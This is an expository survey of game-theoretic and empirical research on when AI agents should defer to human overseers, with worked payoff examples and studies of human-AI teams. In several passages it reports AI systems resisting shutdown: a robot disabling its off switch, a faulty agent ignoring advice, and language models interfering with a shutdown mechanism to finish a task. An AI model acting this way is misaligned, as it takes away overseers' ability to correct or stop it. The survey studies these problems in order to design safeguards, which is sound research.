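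### Why better information can mean fewer questions

As with a single decision-maker, an extra signal never lowers the best result that two players with a common payoff can achieve if they coordinate their policies as well as possible. However, Garber and colleagues found a case in which a better-informed human does not get more of the decisions.

The human's computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

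| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses whenever that digit is 1 and approves on version 2.0. The assistant does best by always asking, for an average payoff of (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. If she sees the full number, she can also approve on version 1.1, where type B earns 3. The assistant should then ask about type B but run type A without asking, which raises the average to 8/6, or 4/3.

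The assistant stops asking about type A because the human's answers about it have become less useful. Her refusals used to lose 1 point on version 1.0 but prevent a loss of 2 points on version 1.1. She now approves type A on version 1.1 and refuses it only on version 1.0, where it would have worked.

Giving the assistant better information can instead mean that it should ask more often. In another of their examples, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If it can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, it should ask in one case out of three. If it can also tell "some" from "many", it should ask in two out of three, and the average payoff rises from 5/3 to 11/6.

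Messages from the human can also make the assistant ask more often. In a larger example, the assistant should ask 20% of the time if the human can't send a message first, and 40% of the time if she can send one of two messages. If she could report her whole observation, it would never need to ask. How often an agent defers therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it relies on the human's information.

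### What a question reveals

If an assistant asks only about modern code, the human can infer from a question that the code is modern. In the file example, this inference makes no difference because she would give the same answers without it. In other cases, the players lose a great deal if she fails to make it.

Garber and colleagues show this with a human who sees a number and an agent that sees a letter. Again, all six combinations are equally likely, and not acting yields 0.

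| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

This human ignores the agent's choice to ask, and approves whenever the action's average payoff over both letters is positive. If she can tell only whether the number is 3, she approves when it isn't, because the four payoffs for the other numbers average 1/4. The agent's best response is to ask when it sees A and switch itself off when it sees B, which gives an average payoff of (1 + 2) / 6 = 1/2.

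If the human can also tell 1 from 2, she refuses at 2, where the average payoff is −1/2. The agent's best option is then to ask every time, and the average payoff drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so her better information makes both players worse off. If she had understood that the agent would ask only when it saw A, she would have approved at 2 and kept the average at 1/2.

Such a human is plausible. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand usually reasoned only one or two steps ahead about each other. They also proved that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

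Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a more practical example. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which its supervisor can't see from the floor. The action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects the action to be worth

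0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49,

and she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Each question carries a penalty of 100. Since a question would change nothing, the robot doesn't ask, and it carries out an action that it knows to be dangerous.

If the robot and its supervisor both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from the question that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the robot. Tong therefore recommends designing the system so that its questions are credible, for instance by keeping them rare enough to be informative. A supervisor can also learn from accidents that the robot's actions are riskier than she thought. The robot may be able to spare her those accidents by asking even when it expects her to ignore the first question, because she can take that question into account the next time.

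### Testing the assumptions

Garber and colleagues assume that the players have the same goal and both know the rules of the game, that there is only one decision, that asking questions carries no penalty, and that the human is rational. The assumption about questions matters least in the file example, where asking about modern code is worthwhile with any penalty below 2.5.

An error in the agent's goal matters much more. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an agent that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value the risky action has and can advise the agent. But one agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so that it values the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50, and it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. This loses 50 in one case out of twenty,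 or 2.5 on average, and the agents could not make up that loss even by earning 2 in every other case.

Giving a faulty agent more information doesn't help, because the agent misjudges what the information implies. An off switch doesn't help either if the agent can decide whether to obey it. But if the designers hard-code the shutdown, the human can recommend the safe action and switch off any agent that does something else. The nine agents in ten that work properly earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This protection fails if a faulty agent can avoid the situations where the switch works.

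The assumption of a rational human is also hard to justify. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) includes an irrational human who always picks the worse option. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call such a human unrealistic, although the original physician in the treatment problem behaves this way. They instead model a human who is rational within the limits of her abilities, and prove that a robot will remain under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants. A robot that relies on a single best guess may stop deferring to her.

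They also point out that people can look irrational when they aren't. Someone who must choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently on different days. A robot that mistakes this for poor judgement has less reason to defer to her.

Models with many steps need further conditions. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an agent choose at every step whether to act or ask. They assume that asking is a burden on the agent, and that a single quantity tracks how each player's results change when only that player changes policy. Under these conditions, if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the human can't be worse off. They advise designers to set the rewards and penalties so that the conditions hold, since nothing guarantees them otherwise.

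Designers also cannot assume that the two players start with the same beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of part of Benavoli and colleagues' work, describes a shared starting belief as unlikely in practice but does not settle what happens without one. If the warehouse supervisor were wrong about when the robot asks, she could misread its question.

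### Reasons to keep the human in charge

An agent that defers only because the human has information will stop deferring once it can get that information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a weakness of the approach, along with its reliance on the agent's uncertainty being well calibrated and the human's interventions being informative.

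*Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent that learns its goal from a human will respect her wish to shut it down if four conditions hold. One condition is that the agent knows everything she has observed, which is false in exactly the cases where her information would be valuable.

In these models, the human would have nothing to do if the agent had a full model of its environment and could also observe the hidden state. But the agent's designers might wrongly believe that its model is correct. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the agent having the right beliefs and goals. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what the human cares about, so the pair of policies that maximises it may not be the best for her.

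In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) responds to their results by giving the agent a separate reward for deferring. In order of priority, the agent should wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task well. The weights on these goals are so far apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. The agent therefore always waits, whatever it and the human have observed.

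In the file example, always waiting lowers the average from 1.75 to 1 if the assistant can only ask for permission. But Nayebi's agent can also send messages. If it told the human which type of code it had, she could make the right choice every time, and the average would be 2. Keeping the decision with a human therefore loses nothing, even by the model's own standard, if the agent can tell her everything relevant and she can use it well. It leads to worse results when the agent knows more than it can explain in time, or when she reasons badly.

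Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi proved that an agent can meet the requirements for accepting human control and still do harm on average, for instance if the human approves harmful actions. To rule this out, he assumes the human switches the agent off whenever she expects it to do more harm than good. His guarantee also depends on how accurately the agent can measure things like honesty and irreversible effects, and he expects measuring them to be difficult in tasks that last for hours.

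Benavoli and colleagues would give strict priority only to the shutdown instruction, so that no amount of task reward could outweigh it. They cite tests in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A human with this narrower authority can stop the agent without having to make its other decisions.

A hospital could let the program choose each treatment after reading the physician's intention, and let someone on staff stop the program at any time. That person shouldn't be the same physician, who would see the program reject her choice at every visit and might well switch it off. Someone who watched the results could decide better, since success rates of 82% and 22% are easy to tell apart after a few dozen visits.

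## What studies with real people show

The advisers in the treatment problem, Tag and RockSample were computer programs whose mistakes followed a formula or a fixed rule. Real people get distracted, misread maps and sometimes lie. Researchers have also mostly studied people alongside systems whose models are incomplete, so the evidence tests the argument only in parts. Some studies test whether people have information that a system lacks, and others whether people or systems get better results by working together.

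### A drone with a human lookout

In *HARPS*, Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested 36 people on a search task much like Tag. A simulated drone had to get within 75 metres of a target that moved around a large landscape by road or on foot. The drone's planner modelled the task as a POMDP and the person as an extra, unreliable sensor. Participants watched seven cameras across the landscape. They could draw and label areas on a map, such as a pond or a wood, and tell the drone that the target was or was not inside, near or north of one of them.

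Each participant did three runs of up to 15 minutes, in random order. In one they could only answer the drone's questions, in one they could only volunteer information, and in one they could do both. Burks and colleagues also ran the drone 40 times without human input.

| Help from a person | Captures | Capture rate | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 338 seconds |
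| Answers questions | 28 of 36 | 77.8% | 303 seconds |
| Volunteers information | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 313 seconds |
| Does both | 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 305 seconds |

The paper gives the drone's success rate on its own as both 47.5% and 45.5%, but only 47.5% matches a whole number of captures in 40 runs (19). The average times are similar because they leave out the failed runs.

Some participants helped the drone find the target quickly in all three runs, while others failed repeatedly. Participants answered 57% of the drone's questions on average, and some said they had trouble noticing that it had asked one. How often they answered had no clear effect on the results. The drone tended to capture the target faster with participants who gave more accurate information, but accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation in capture time.

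Extra information sometimes seemed to hurt. In three of the four runs with the most sketches, the drone failed while repeating the same routes. Each new sketch gave the planner more possible questions to consider in its limited planning time. The drone could not make full use of the extra information, so the guarantee that free information never lowers the expected reward did not apply.

Some false reports helped. One participant placed the target in the wrong area, but the report drew the drone in roughly the right direction, and later answers corrected the error. Another used a report as a command, knowingly giving false information to get the drone away from a town it kept searching because of the dense roads there. Burks and colleagues note that truthfully reporting that the target was not in the town would have worked equally well.

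The drone started with a coarse map, far short of a full model, and the sketches could change its assumptions about how it and the target could move through an area. People therefore filled gaps in its model, made up for its limited planning and told it about the current state. The experiment shows that real people can roughly double the capture rate, but not how much of the gain would remain if the drone had started with a perfect map and unlimited computing power.

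### Do physicians know more than the score?

A more direct way to look for private information is to compare cases for which the system has identical data. Alur, Laine and colleagues did this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), using the records of 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency physicians decided whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood values.

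The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients met this definition. Judged this way, simple rules based on the score were more accurate than the physicians:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
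|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were cautious, since sending a seriously ill patient home is much worse than keeping someone in hospital overnight unnecessarily. Their accuracy alone doesn't show whether they knew something that the score left out, so Alur and colleagues paired patients who had the same values for all nine facts and asked what would happen if each pair swapped decisions. If the physicians had no further information, a swap would be as likely to correct mistakes as to create them.

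In 1,000 identical pairs, swapping would have created errors in 42 and removed errors in 2. It would have made no difference in the rest, where both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Such a lopsided result would almost never occur by chance (p < 0.001). The physicians must have been using information that the score ignores, such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

The effect is real but small. Randomly shuffling the decisions within each pair would have added about 40 mistakes among these 2,000 patients, lowering accuracy by two percentage points. However, nearly all of the decisions were admissions, which left few pairs that could show the physicians' knowledge.

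This procedure tests one of the four conditions for human input to help, that the input depends on the hidden state even after accounting for the information the system has. But it accounts only for the nine facts in the score. A program with access to the full medical record might already have the information about the blood thinners.

The physicians' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure that a patient at home can't, so admission could make a "serious" outcome more likely. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and because they counted patients who had to come back. They still list it as a general limitation of the test.

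### Patients who look alike to every model

Exact matches are rare when the input is an image, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group cases that no model in a given set can tell apart. They then check whether human opinions still predict the outcome within each group. They proved that if human opinions are predictive within a group, a simple formula based on them can predict better there than any model in the set.

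One study tested eight leading image models and three radiologists on detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But all eight models classified the same 148 patients as having a collapsed lung, and the published success rates imply that only 106 of them did.

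| | Collapsed lungs recognised, of 106 | Other patients cleared, of 42 | Correct answers, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

All three radiologists could partly separate patients whom the models treated alike. Alur and colleagues measured performance by the correlation between answers and the truth, and by that measure each radiologist beat every model on these patients. But following a radiologist instead of the models would have added at most one correct diagnosis.

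When radiologist 1 saw no collapse, the probability of a collapse fell from 72% to 17/35, or 49%. This large drop is only just enough to change the diagnosis of a doctor who considers both kinds of error equally bad. As in the guessing game, how useful the information is depends on the decision. A doctor who most wants to avoid missing a collapse would ignore it, while one who most wants to avoid unnecessary treatment would find it very useful.

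The radiologists in this test saw only the X-ray and had no other information about the patient. They interpreted the same image differently from the model, and a better model might learn to read it as they did. Alur and colleagues regard the result as a minimum for what a physician who also examines the patient could add.

A similar pattern appeared in a task where people did see more than the program. Participants looked at a photo of a group that had tried an escape room, where players must solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether the group had succeeded. The program received only 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. Even so, people's guesses helped predict success among photos that the program scored similarly.

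### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Both studies by Alur and colleagues concern single predictions, not sequences of actions. Unlike a diagnosis, a treatment changes the patient's state at the next visit. A person who predicts well may also have no useful advice about which action to take. For example, in the clinic that Park and Lee described, the physician's intention helped a great deal in predicting each patient's prospects, but the best treatment was the same for everyone.

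*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the pairing test to college advisers, examining whether their actions are linked to students' later results in ways that administrative data can't explain. Advisers who use private knowledge to match their help to students would produce such a link, but so would help that works even when advisers give it out at random. The paper therefore treats the link as necessary for expert targeting, but not as proof of it.

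### How much of the information people use

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what one party could add to another as the best expected reward from using both parties' judgements minus the best expected reward from using one party's alone. This is Howard's value of information, starting from what a person or program has already decided.

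One study of chest X-rays used blood tests linked to heart problems as the correct answer. Radiologists' written reports added value to the predictions of all five image models tested, and each model added value to the reports. Because the comparison starts from the models' predictions rather than the images, it doesn't show whether the radiologists had information that the models lacked or made better use of the same picture.

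Another of their examples shows how people can fail to use helpful information from an AI model. In data from 5,524 participants who judged whether videos were genuine or fake, the model's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's own judgements carried about 15%. When people saw the model's prediction before giving a final answer, their answers carried about 30%, although they could have reached 65% by copying the model.

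Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that the participants couldn't interpret. That model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, and the other reduced it by 6.0. When the display also highlighted where the model had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points, respectively. Here too, an adviser's accuracy doesn't fully predict how useful it is, though the researchers designed the task so that one model would have more to add.

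These are again single predictions, and in the last two examples the person makes the final judgement.

### When the combination does worse

People can also add noise. Alur and colleagues cite a study of judges in Louisiana who gave young offenders longer sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. A program that used those sentences as evidence about the offenders would need to correct for the effect of the football results.

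The largest survey of how people and AI perform together is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result would be at about the 36th percentile of the better party's results.

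*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a 2024 paper by the same researchers, reported similar results, mostly with older kinds of AI. Combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two, human or AI, by 0.23. They tended to beat both when people were better than the AI alone, and to fall short when the AI was better.

The results behind these averages vary widely between experiments. Leaving out unusual results reduces the latest shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Picking the better party after seeing the results also slightly overstates its performance, because some of its lead will be luck. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

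The proof that an advice-using agent never does worse than an unassisted one assumes that whoever makes the decision interprets the advice correctly, so the shortfall does not contradict it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often beats either alone, while the results are much less predictable when people respond to an AI's output. An advice-using agent resembles the statistical method because it takes the human's own intention and works out how much weight to give it.

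The survey is therefore stronger evidence against letting people make the final decision than against using their advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this comparison doesn't establish causation.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a working example of agents that ask for advice and can reject it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who respond when a car requests information, but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car's driving system decides whether to use the answer. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so staff time came to less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

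At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

The arrangement closely matches the advice-using agent, but there is little public evidence of how much the advice helps. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how often the car follows the advice, or compare the results with what the car would have done alone. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions, including one about how often people intervene, to seven companies that operate driverless vehicles in the United States. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that specific details of its remote operations were sensitive commercial information.

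A self-driving car on public roads is also far from having a full model of its environment. Its designers can't list every way that a police officer might direct traffic or a building site might block a lane. A remote worker who sees only the car's own camera images helps mainly by interpreting the scene better than the car does. A worker who knows from another source that a road is closed gives the car information it could not have worked out.

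### Repairing a phone through its owner

In telephone support, the missing information is easier to identify. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as support agents for a phone company. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but it can't see the phone. If the customer has no signal because the phone is in aeroplane mode, the agent has to ask the customer to check and then to switch the mode off. Another language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone.

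Barres and colleagues describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with two players, each of whom sees and controls part of the environment. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the 114 phone tasks and its o4-mini solved 42%. When the agent could read and operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher.

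That difference measures how much worse the agent does when it has to work through another person. It doesn't measure the value of the person's information, because the agent gained the ability to control the phone as well as see it. With neither that control nor the customer, the agent would have failed every task that required a change on the phone.

The drop in performance has since almost disappeared, at least with simulated customers. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists top scores of 99.1%, equivalent to solving 113 of the 114 tasks. Language models can now reliably find out the state of a device from a cooperative simulated customer and guide it through the repair.

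Of these cases, this one comes closest to giving the agent a full model. The agent has written instructions for diagnosing and fixing each problem, and its tools behave predictably, so the main thing it doesn't know is the state of the phone. It also doesn't know the exact probabilities of what the customer will do or report.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the customers were simulated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers, on 165 shop and airline tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They also gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used the same benchmark,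 also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Customers in those tasks only had to talk, whereas customers repairing a phone must also find the right setting, change it and report correctly what they see, which gives real people more opportunities to make mistakes.
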